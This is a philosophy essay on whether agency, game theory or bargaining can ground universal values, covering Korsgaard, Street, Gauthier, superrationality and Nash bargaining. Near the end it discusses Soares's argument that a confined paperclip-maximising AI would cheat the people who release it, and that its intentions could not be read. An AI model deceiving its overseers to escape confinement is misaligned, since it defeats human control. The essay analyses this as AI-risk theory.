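Even if an agent values her own humanity for its own sake, she might not value anyone else's. Similarly, if being a parent committed people to loving their own children, it would not commit them to loving every child. Korsgaard addresses this problem in the last lecture of *The Sources of Normativity*. She thinks that reasons resemble the meanings of words, which can't be private to one speaker. If a stranger calls out your name, you can't hear it as mere noise, and if you walk on, you are ignoring him. In the same way, she thinks, a person who asks you to stop tormenting him gives you a reason to stop. She also argues in this lecture that a natural extension of her argument gives other animals moral standing.

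It seems right that we can't help understanding each other, but we can understand a reason without having it. The chess player could see why her opponent should take her queen, even though she had no reason to help him.

### What an ideal agent would want

In *A constitutivist theory of reasons*, Smith (2013) argues that being an agent sets a standard, just as being a toaster does. A toaster is a device for browning bread, so a good one browns it without burning it. Smith thinks an ideal agent fully exercises two capacities, to know the world and to realise its desires in it. These can conflict. For example, a man who wants to believe that he sings well, regardless of whether he does, can be sure of getting what he wants only by ignoring the evidence. Smith argues that an ideal agent would have a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge, since this would remove the conflict.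 It would also want not to interfere with itself in the future, because an agent that set out to undermine its later self would already be less than ideal. He thinks it would be arbitrary to limit this concern to oneself, so he concludes that an ideal agent wants not to interfere with anyone's use of these capacities and wants to help everyone to have them. On his view, what is good relative to you is what your ideal counterpart would want for its own sake, so everyone has reason to help and not to interfere, even a man whose only desire is to have fun by torturing babies.

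Michael Bukoski objected that agents need not be built to last, since a good missile destroys itself, and that other people differ from one's future self in ways that may matter. Lindeman, in *Functional Constitutivism's Misunderstood Resources*, replies that a missile completes its task, whereas nobody ever finishes caring for her friends or looking after her health, so an agent with such desires always needs its capacities. Lindeman adds that any agent might one day depend on any other, so only an agent that wants to help everyone can be sure of not undermining itself. But some agents have desires they can finish satisfying, like the one whose only goal was to fetch a quart of milk. The point about dependence also seems to support a narrower desire, to help whoever turns out to matter to one's own future, because any agent might also become an enemy, and helping an enemy realise its desires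 could undermine one's own capacities.

### Why be an agent?

Suppose one of these arguments worked, and nobody could be an agent without valuing humanity. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), David Enoch asked why this should matter to anyone. He imagined someone who doesn't care whether his movements count as actions and is happy to be a *shmagent*, which is very like an agent but lacks the aims that agency supposedly requires. Even if playing chess requires caring about checkmate, that doesn't give a man a reason to care about it if he has no reason to play chess. Enoch thinks constitutive arguments face the same problem, because they need a reason to be an agent, which agency itself can't supply.

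Defenders usually reply that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Someone who gives up chess can do something else, but anything he does on purpose is still an action. Even asking "Why should I be an agent?" is asking for a reason, which is something agents do. So the shmagent can't raise his challenge from outside agency.

Enoch accepts that we can't opt out of being agents, but says we might still take part half-heartedly or under protest. Nobody can opt out of ageing, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a reason to age. A defender of the view that agency commits us to values can answer that ageing doesn't depend on accepting any standards, whereas a person who asks for a reason already accepts whatever standards make something count as one. If he demands a further reason to accept those standards, it is hard to see what could satisfy him.

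This reply seems convincing for the most basic standards. James Skidmore imagines a man who says he intends to spend the weekend at the beach. The man knows he can get there only by bus and says he isn't taking the bus, yet he keeps talking about how relaxing it will be. It's hard to believe that he has the aim at all, rather than that he is pursuing it badly. A torturer who chooses his victims, buys his equipment and hides the evidence is much easier to understand. He is plainly acting, even though he doesn't value other people's humanity, so valuing it can't be part of acting. Counterexamples like this are easier to find when a constitutive argument includes more in agency.

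Gewirth and Korsgaard would say that the torturer acts but is inconsistent, because his agency commits him to a value he violates. That view is possible, but it means that the inescapability of agency secures only the argument's starting point, and the argument still depends on the disputed steps. Smith would say that the torturer is an agent but not an ideal one. Smith can't use the usual reply to Enoch, that agency is inescapable, because we can easily fail to be ideal agents even if we may be unable to stop being agents. He relies instead on his separate view that a person's reasons depend on what his ideal counterpart would want. Enoch allows in *Constitutivism* that, if Smith is right, Smith's version is better placed than earlier ones to answer such objections.

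### Street's coherent Caligula

Street holds that value depends on agents' attitudes, and she doubts that any particular values follow from agency itself. Guardo's *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* quotes her definition of *constructivism*, on which a fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgment that it is a reason survives scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgments about reasons. Street defends a Humean version of constructivism, on which people's reasons depend on the values they happen to start with, while Korsgaard holds the Kantian version, on which some moral judgments are true from every standpoint.

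Street doesn't think that every craving creates a reason. *Practical Reason Not as Such* (Walden 2018) quotes a passage in which Street contrasts wanting a donut with valuing, such as taking the fact that a friend lent you her car as a reason to do her a favour now. Valuing has its own standards. If I judge that I have conclusive reason to do something, and I attend to the matter, I can't also deny that I have reason to take the necessary means. People can therefore be badly wrong about their reasons, because their judgments may conflict or rest on false beliefs.

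Street's coherent Caligula, an example from Allan Gibbard, shows how much this view permits. He enjoys torturing people, knows exactly what it does to them, and has no other value that conflicts with it. Street thinks such a person is possible and would have conclusive reason to torture people for fun. The historical emperor was probably not like this. Most cruel people care about something that their cruelty endangers, such as their families or their safety, so they may have reason to stop. We can call the coherent Caligula cruel, and our values give us every reason to stop him, but Street doesn't think we can accuse him of a mistake in reasoning.

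Maclure (2020), in *Context, Intersubjectivism, and Value*, tries to make this kind of view less alarming. He compares values with money and football tournaments, which exist only because people have certain beliefs and practices, but which no single person can abolish. Someone who refuses to treat others as equals can't make the rest of us give up the principle that they are equals. The comparison may reassure people who worry that their own values are arbitrary, but it doesn't give Caligula a reason to share them.

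Street also objects to the form of Korsgaard's argument. "If you are an agent, you must value your humanity" might state an independent truth about what there is reason to value, but constructivists reject such truths. Or it might state a truth about the concept of an agent, like "to be a parent, you must have a child", but then it gives nobody a reason to value their humanity. Something that takes nothing to be a reason isn't an agent, so the concept of an agent gives it no reason to start taking things to be reasons.

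A Kantian can answer that Street's own principle about means provides a third option. By that principle, anyone with an end has reason to take the necessary means to it, and some means, such as being alive, may be necessary for every end. If so, every agent has an instrumental reason to stay alive that doesn't depend on any particular end. Street could avoid this conclusion by giving up the principle, but she needs it to explain how people can be mistaken about their reasons.

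This seems a fair reply to the charge that such arguments must fail because of their form, but the argument shows only that Caligula has reasons to look after his health and stay out of prison, which would help him torture more people. To show that he has a reason to spare his victims, the Kantian still has to argue from what Caligula needs to what others may claim from him, as Gewirth and Korsgaard tried to do.

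Street later qualified her view in a 2016 essay, arguing that one conclusion about reasons, constructivism itself, does follow from every standpoint. She was responding to the worry that constructivism is trivial. If judgments about reasons are true only relative to a standpoint, a realist might say that constructivism is false relative to her own standpoint and remain a realist. Street replied that her Darwinian argument against realism uses only assumptions that the realist must accept.

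Guardo thinks this is inconsistent with another of Street's views, that reasons for *belief* also depend on one's standpoint. The Darwinian argument assumes that a realist should accept whatever her other beliefs make very likely, and that she should judge scientific explanations by features such as simplicity. Guardo imagines a believer called Shannon who usually reasons this way, but who doesn't think she should draw a conclusion that would make her severely depressed. If her reasons for belief depend on her standpoint, she has no reason to accept that most of her values are probably mistaken, so the argument doesn't work on her. Guardo doesn't think this is a serious problem for Street, because actual realists do accept the argument's assumptions. Guardo also offers another answer to the worry about triviality. Constructivism is a claim about how to evaluate judgments about what people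 should do, not one of those judgments, so it need not apply to itself.

Even if Street is right, the universal conclusion is about what reasons are and doesn't determine what anyone should value, so the coherent Caligula could accept it and feel vindicated.

### Bodies and manners

Korsgaard and Street ask how much follows from practical reason as such and how much from each agent's own values. Walden argues that some influences on what we do fit into neither group, and he compares them to grammar. A speaker has aims, such as asking for a cup of tea, and there are also features that any language must have. English grammar isn't universal, since other languages have different grammars, but it isn't one of the speaker's aims either, and she can't change it just by deciding to.

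Social norms can work like this once people have internalised them. In Walden's example, a man called Igor arrives at a museum and joins the queue. He sees the row of people as a queue, and so as something to wait in, without weighing the pros and cons of walking to the front. Even if he is sceptical about queuing and doesn't care what others think of him, he might never seriously consider pushing in. If he grew up in a culture of honour, he may likewise hear an insult as calling for a duel. Walden calls such an internalised pattern a *schema*. Schemas make some options stand out and hide others, and they can persist even when people consciously resist them.

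His other example is the body. For an embodied person who wants to drink tea, the question of how to drink it just is the question of how to bring her body into contact with it. She doesn't first list every logically possible way of getting it into her mouth and then rule out teleportation. Walden thinks this makes her body different from a fact such as the café's location on Main Street, which she has to take into account once she is deliberating. Her body shapes the deliberation from the start, so she sees things as near or far and within or out of reach.

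So far these are claims about psychology. To show that schemas and bodies also affect what reasons people have, Walden points to a gap in Street's view. Suppose someone insults Igor, who values his honour. A constructivist would presumably say that Igor has reason to issue a challenge. But Street's principle covers only necessary means, and a duel isn't necessary, since Igor might find an ingenious way to humiliate the man, or persuade the whole community that honour has nothing to do with revenge. Street could fill the gap by supposing that Igor has an attitude to each of these alternatives, but Walden thinks Igor's schema explains his behaviour better and more simply. Given the options the schema leaves open, the challenge *is* necessary, so Igor has a reason to make it.

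Walden supports this with a comparison to science. Infinitely many theories are logically consistent with any set of observations, so scientists also rely on a shared background, which Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm, to decide which problems to work on and what counts as a good solution. A Newtonian physicist and a phlogiston chemist could each have good reasons relative to their own background, even though logic alone didn't require either background.

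He then applies the idea to morality. If people grow up without ever treating petty theft as an option, they have no reason to commit it in ordinary cases, whether or not they have any particular attitude to property. This gives moral norms a force that doesn't depend entirely on what a person values. But Walden acknowledges that it falls well short of what Kant wanted. Communities differ, people can leave them, and professional burglars can train themselves to see opportunities that others miss. Walden ends by suggesting that differences in schemas and bodies may amount to different forms of practical reason, with different standards of correctness.

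The case for this seems weaker for schemas than for bodies. Suppose a friend points out that Igor could save both his honour and his life with a witty reply. We would normally say that he had reason to do this all along and that his schema had kept him from seeing it. Walden can say that Igor's options changed when his friend spoke, but then it is hard to explain why the advice was *good*. Bodies don't raise this problem, because Igor still couldn't teleport if a friend suggested it.

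If Walden is right about bodies, an inference that is sound for humans might not be sound for other agents. Walden says that if Igor wants to see Manet's *Olympia* up close, it follows without further premises that he has some reason to move his body to a particular region of space. Concluding that he has a reason to fly to Paris requires a further premise about where the painting is. An alien that could detach its eyes and send them anywhere could want to see *Olympia* up close without having any reason to move the rest of its body. It might find the human inference puzzling until someone explained what human bodies are like.

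A decision theorist could say more simply that the human and the alien both choose the best available act, and that their bodies determine which acts are available. Walden's evidence that the difference goes deeper is mostly about how deliberation seems to the person deliberating, and it isn't clear that this should decide what counts as a form of reason. People who learn to use a wheelchair or an artificial arm come to see different things as within reach, but we wouldn't usually say that they have acquired a new form of practical reason. On either description, a creature's body doesn't settle its final values, since two aliens with detachable eyes could disagree about whether *Olympia* was worth looking at.

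Arguments for universal values may depend on the kind of body an agent has. Gewirth's list of necessary goods includes physical integrity, which would matter much less to a creature that could regrow any part it lost. Smith argues from an agent's concern for its future self to concern for other people, and his critics object that a future self is different from another person. But if a creature regularly divided into two equal halves, both halves would have an equal claim to be its future self, even though they would be separate individuals. Such creatures might find concern for certain others as natural as humans find prudence, although this would not show that reason requires either.

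## What agents with different values have reason to agree on

Agents with different values can have reason to agree to hold back when each gets more of what it wants if they all do. For example, a general who doesn't care whether the enemy starves may still sign a truce that spares both sides' supply lines if both armies would otherwise starve. He doesn't have to share the enemy's goals or think the enemy has a right to food. Some philosophers have hoped to derive rules for all rational agents from agreements like this. Unlike the argument from agency to rights, their argument assumes only that agents have ends and can affect one another.

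Suppose a human and the budding alien arrange a swap, after which they will never deal with each other again. Each leaves a sealed crate at a halfway point and takes home the other's. Each can fill its crate with goods the other wants or leave it empty. The table gives their utilities, with the human's first.

| | Alien sends goods | Alien sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Human sends goods** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
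| **Human sends nothing** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Whatever the alien does, the human does better by leaving her crate empty. She gets 5 instead of 3 if the alien fills its crate, and 1 instead of 0 if it doesn't. The same is true for the alien. If each picks its best act, both get 1, although both would prefer 3.

These utilities already include everything the two care about, so a human who felt guilty enough about cheating would not assign 5 to it and would be playing a different game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) lists guilt among the traditional ways to reconcile morality with self-interest. Here, guilt that lowered her utility from cheating by more than 2 would make honesty her best reply to an honest partner. But this works only on creatures that feel guilt, and the alien may not.

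Another traditional answer, going back to Hobbes and Hume, is that cheats lose future partners. Suppose that after each swap there is a probability *d* of another, and that traders send empty crates to anyone who has cheated an honest partner. An honest trader then expects 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while one who cheats from the start expects 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). The honest trader does at least as well if *d* is 1/2 or more. This argument would apply even to an alien that felt no guilt, but it requires traders to know who has cheated, which becomes harder as their numbers grow. It also doesn't single out honesty, since nobody can gain by sending a full crate if everyone else always sends empty ones.

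### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

Neither answer helps with a single swap between agents who feel no guilt. The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even they can have reason to cooperate. His book *Morals by Agreement* (1986) defends morality as a rational, impartial constraint on the pursuit of one's own interests. He asks which disposition would best serve an agent's utility function, without criticising the function itself.

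A *straightforward maximiser* always picks the act with the highest expected utility. A *constrained maximiser* cooperates if she expects the other party to cooperate too, and if both would do better that way than if neither cooperated. Otherwise she acts like a straightforward maximiser. If people can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, while any pair that includes a straightforward maximiser gets 1 each. So a constrained maximiser does as well as a straightforward one when she meets a straightforward maximiser, and better when she meets another constrained maximiser.

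MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* sets out the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility one can practically get from dealing with people who share it. Second, once one has acquired the disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics have attacked both steps.

The first step depends on how well agents can read each other. Gauthier assumes only that they can do so better than chance. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the population are constrained maximisers. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *s*, and otherwise both defect. When one meets a straightforward maximiser, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability *e*, and he exploits her. Working through the payoffs in the table, constrained maximisers do better on average if

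*s*/*e* > (1 + 3*r*)/2*r*

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they must recognise each other more than 2.5 times as often as they are fooled to gain from their constraint. If only a tenth are, they must do so more than 6.5 times as often, and a lone constrained maximiser can never gain. An agent that could fake the disposition perfectly would do best. So whether an agent has reason to be trustworthy depends on how many others are trustworthy and how easily others can detect its disposition.

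The second step raises a harder problem. Suppose the alien correctly judges that the human is a constrained maximiser and sends its full crate first. She can now send nothing and get 5, or keep her word and get 3. Her disposition has already earned the alien's trust, so she gains nothing more by acting on it. Gauthier replies that if a disposition is rational, so are the choices that express it. But it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. In an example that Parfit took from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man rationally takes a drug that makes him crazy for a while, so that threats no longer work on him, even though he then acts irrationally.

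According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Gauthier later restated his view in terms of plans. He argued that carrying out a plan can be rational if adopting it was, even when some steps are not the best available at the time. Most game theorists prefer to treat the choice of a disposition as an earlier move in a larger game. They would advise the human to bind herself before the swap if she can, which is already rational under ordinary theory, and to cheat if she can't.

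*On Functional Decision Theory* discusses a puzzle with the same structure. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a transparent box if she expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise. A second transparent box always holds $1,000. The article argues that it is rational to take both, because you are then certain to get $1,000 more, even though nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million and most people who take both leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagree, because they think we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent who has it.

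The two sides agree on more than they dispute about values. Both can accept that an agent has reason to become someone who keeps agreements if it needs others' trust and they can tell what kind of agent it is. They disagree about whether it still has reason to keep an agreement when it would gain by breaking it. The agent could avoid that question by coming to value promise-keeping for its own sake, like Bostrom's agent whose goals others could inspect, because cheating would then no longer be worth 5 to it.

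### Partners who think alike

Gauthier's agents cooperate because each can see what the other is like. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that two agents could cooperate without seeing this if they knew that they reasoned in the same way. In his *Scientific American* column in 1983, he described asking twenty friends to choose, without discussion, whether to cooperate or defect. He counted each choice against the other nineteen, using the payoffs in the table as dollars. Each friend would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

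Hofstadter reasoned that his friends all faced the same problem, so if there was a rational choice, it would be the same for everyone. Either all of them would cooperate or all would defect, and everyone would prefer that all cooperate. He called this reasoning *superrationality*. Fourteen of his friends defected and made $43 each, while the six who cooperated got $15 each.

Cooperating can be the better choice even if I am not certain that the other player will choose as I do. Suppose the other player's choice matches mine with probability *q*, whichever I make. If I cooperate, I expect 3*q*. If I defect, I expect 1 × *q* + 5 × (1 − *q*), which is 5 − 4*q*. Cooperating is better when 3*q* is greater than 5 − 4*q*, or when *q* is greater than 5/7 (about 71%). Two of Hofstadter's friends picked at random would have made the same choice only 56% of the time.

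Confidence that the other agent will cooperate isn't enough to make cooperating my better choice. Let *a* be the probability that the other cooperates given that I do, and *b* the probability that it cooperates given that I defect. Cooperating is better when 3*a* is greater than 1 + 4*b*. If the other is certain to cooperate whatever I do, both probabilities are 1, and I should defect. If *a* is 90% and *b* is 50%, I should still defect, since I expect 2.7 from cooperating and 3 from defecting.

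These calculations follow *evidential decision theory*, which treats my choice as evidence about the other's. *Causal decision theory* ignores this evidence because my choice has no effect on what the other does. If *p* is the probability that the other cooperates, I expect 3*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + 1 from defecting, so defecting is better by *p* + 1, whatever *p* is. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that both theories recommend the act with the best distribution of outcomes, but the causal theory holds fixed whatever is outside my control.

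An example shows why many philosophers side with the causal theory. Suppose a gene makes people fond of olives and also gives them a disease. Eating olives would then be evidence of the disease, but it would be silly to give them up for that reason. Evidential reasoning seems less silly in Hofstadter's case when the other player is an exact copy of you. You can then be almost certain that it will do whatever you do, and ignoring this leaves you 2 worse off. *Decisions are not about changing the world* even says that deciding is a way of learning which world you live in. A causal theorist can answer that you would still do better to defect, whatever your copy does. Isaacs and Levinstein don't think the evidential policy is clearly irrational when described in these general terms, and it would be rash to base a universal norm on either theory.

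Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) extends Hofstadter's idea to agents who will never meet and who want different things. It starts from the possibility that the universe is large enough to contain many distant agents who reason about such problems as we do. Suppose one civilisation wants there to be more music anywhere in the universe, and another wants more planets left untouched. Each can do the other a favour that sets back its own goal by 1 unit and advances the other's by 3. If doing the favour raises the probability that the other does the same by *d*, the expected gain is 3*d* − 1, so an evidential reasoner would do it if *d* were greater than 1/3. If there were many such civilisations, and each one's favours benefited all the others, a much weaker correlation with each could be enough.

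Oesterheld argues that all participants should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions to get the full benefit of cooperation. This comes closer than any other argument from cooperation to giving different agents a shared goal. But each agent adopts the sum as the best way to get what it already wants, and would drop it if it learned that the others' choices didn't depend on reasoning like its own. The argument doesn't apply to agents who follow causal decision theory, or to values that distant strangers can't serve. For example, a civilisation beyond the reach of any signal could satisfy a wish for more music to exist, but could do little to satisfy a human's desire for sex.

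### Splitting a hundred units

Two agents who trust each other completely still have to agree on terms. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash described a bargain by the utilities each party could get from a deal and the utility each would have without one. His solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal.

Suppose two parties can share 100 units, and each values every unit equally. Without a deal, the stronger keeps 60 and the weaker gets nothing, and the other 40 go to waste. If the stronger gets *x*, the product of their gains is

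(*x* − 60)(100 − *x*)

This is largest when *x* is 80. The stronger party gets 80 and the weaker 20, so each gains half of the 40 units the deal saves. If the stronger party could keep 90 without a deal, the split would be 95 to 5, and if neither could keep anything, it would be 50 to 50.

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- No other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off.
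- If the parties are in exactly the same position, they gain equally.
- Rescaling a party's utilities doesn't change the result.
- Removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway doesn't change it either.

The last condition is open to question. Suppose the weaker party has no use for more than 30 units. The 80–20 split is still available, so it remains Nash's solution. Gauthier's rule compares each party's gain with the most it could have gained. That maximum is now 40 for the stronger party and 30 for the weaker, so the stronger should get about 83 units and the weaker about 17. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that no proposed solution has every property one might want from a fair procedure. It also reports a view from the entry's earlier version, that the terms of many bargains may depend on precedent or on which outcome happens to stand out.

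Rational agents can therefore fail to agree. Each of our two parties might commit to demanding 30 of the 40 units, expecting the other to give way. They would then lose all 40 between them. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that some deal would always have left both parties better off than conflict, but each party's strategy may still have been the best one given what it knew when it chose. Greater intelligence removes this risk only if it also removes their uncertainty about each other.

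Equal parties may settle on equal shares for a different reason. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled a population in which pairs of agents each claim a third, half or two-thirds of some good, and get nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. In one run of the Stanford Encyclopedia's repeat of his experiment, one agent in six starts by claiming a third, two in six claim half, and three in six claim two-thirds. Those who claim a third always get it. Those who claim half succeed half the time and average a quarter, while those who claim two-thirds average only a ninth and soon dwindle. Without them, claiming half does best, and eventually everyone does it. Most starting mixtures lead to the same result. But Skyrms's agents can't adjust their claims to their partners, and although his model explains how a custom of equal shares could spread, it doesn't show that a rational agent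 must follow it.

### Power, and those who have none

The weaker party's 20 units depend on what happens if talks fail. Richard Braithwaite, the first philosopher to apply this theory to ethics, gave the example of two musicians, Luke and Matthew, who live in adjoining rooms and disturb each other when they play at the same time. If they can't agree, both will play. This is the worst outcome for Luke, but Matthew prefers it to silence. This gives Matthew a *threat advantage*, so he gets more evenings to play. John Rawls objected that dividing things according to threat advantage is hardly a conception of justice.

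Gauthier tried to limit the effect of power by excluding from the bargain anything people had gained by making others worse off. If the stronger party had taken his 60 units from the weaker, they would not count as his. Gauthier argued that people would have no reason to keep a forced deal once the force was gone. This is plausible if the stronger party has to give up his weapons. If he can keep them, the weaker party may well have reason to accept 20 units, and the stronger has no reason within the theory to offer more. The limit therefore seems to rest on a moral judgement, or on an assumption that the parties are roughly equal in power.

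If the stronger party could keep all 100 units without a deal, there would be nothing to bargain over, and the weaker party would get nothing. Jane's cow is roughly in the weaker party's position, because it can't offer Jane anything she couldn't take anyway. Gauthier accepted that his theory leaves out animals and some severely disabled people. Someone like Pearce could bargain on the cow's behalf by offering Jane money for a veggie burger, but then the cow benefits because of what Pearce values.

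Soares made a similar point about artificial intelligence in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* (2022). Soares argues that an AI that wants only paperclips doesn't like cooperating, even if it has the right decision theory. It cooperates with agents like itself because it gets more paperclips that way, and it would defect if its partner were a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, which is the case in the earlier calculation where *a* and *b* are both 1. Soares was responding to people who had inferred from arguments like Hofstadter's that an AI with the right decision theory would be friendly to others, and might leave humanity a few stars even if it wanted only paperclips.

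Soares imagines people who have locked up an AI with different values from theirs and will release it in return for half the universe. They study its code, decide that there is perhaps a 50% chance that it will pay, and let it out. But they would have done the same for an AI that meant to cheat them, so it gains nothing by paying. If they release an AI that will pay with probability *r* and one that won't with probability *s*, paying half is worthwhile only if *r* is more than twice *s*, so they would have to be able to tell the two apart. Soares thinks that people who understood an AI that well could probably build one that shared their values, and so wouldn't need the deal.

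If they ask for less, they don't need to judge as accurately. To get 1% of the universe, *r* has to exceed *s* by only about 1%. Soares replies that even a single star system could be turned into a lot of paperclips, and that a superintelligence could be almost certain that its captors couldn't read its intentions. He presents this reply as a guess, and it is much less secure than the main argument, which follows from the definition of an agent that cares only about paperclips. He also allows that aliens somewhere might trade with the AI for stored copies of human minds. In that case, as with Pearce and the cow, the people would survive because someone else valued their survival.

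### Trade between moralities

The best hope for broad agreement may therefore lie in trade between agents who care about different things. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which explores such trade at length, first argues that people are unlikely to converge on the same moral view and act on it, even with enough time and good advice. People do agree about the value of health, wealth and freedom, but largely because these are useful for so many ends. With far greater resources, someone who thought only pleasure mattered might want to turn lives into undifferentiated bliss, which someone who valued the satisfaction of preferences would regard as a waste. Agreement between people who can pursue their values only a little way is thus weak evidence that they would still agree if they could pursue them much further.

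Forethought thinks convergence would be more likely if something other than shared human tastes drew everyone towards the same view. The arguments for one morality might be stronger than those for any other, or anyone who had a good experience might be inclined to believe that it was good. In either case, aliens and AIs might converge with us too. But Forethought adds that people who came to believe in such a morality might not act on it, and those who expected it to change their motives might avoid learning about it. As with Pearce's argument, the hard part is showing that the knowledge would motivate an agent to act.

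Agents can gain from trade even if their values don't converge. Suppose there are a thousand galaxies. A large group owns 99% of each galaxy but cares only about the Milky Way. A small group owns the remaining 1% and values all galaxies equally, as places for happy beings to live. Without trade, the large group gets 99% of what it wants and the small group gets 1%. If the small group trades its share of the Milky Way for the rest of the other galaxies, the large group gets 100% and the small group gets 99.9%. Some goods can also satisfy two moralities at once. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise.

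These gains depend on what the groups want. If the large group also valued all galaxies equally, but for a purpose that excluded the other's, no exchange would help. Forethought notes that the most similar views may have the least to trade. Two people who worship different gods may want the same temple, while someone who cares mostly about forests can easily make a deal with either. The gains also depend on what would happen without an agreement. A majority that could take the last 1% of the Milky Way by force, or ban whatever only the minority valued, would not need to offer anything in return.

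Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless those who do care hand over their resources. Soares argues that, under a sound decision theory, agents should not give in to threats, because giving in attracts more of them. But a threatener might carry out the threat anyway, and on views that give suffering much more weight than happiness, a few such cases could outweigh everything gained by trade. Forethought therefore thinks it is worth giving up a lot to prevent threats. Most parties might agree to a rule against them, though Forethought doubts that such a rule would be stable. An agent that expected to do most of the threatening would also have little reason to accept it.

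The human and the alien both have reason to accept rules such as keeping promises to those who keep theirs, if they expect to meet again, can find out whether they have cheated each other, and each have something the other can't take by force. The alien could follow those rules for centuries, sending goods that help humans meet and court each other, without seeing why anyone would want sex. The human could likewise send whatever helps the alien to bud. If either became strong enough to take the other's goods by force, it might lose its reason to follow the rules, even though its final values hadn't changed.
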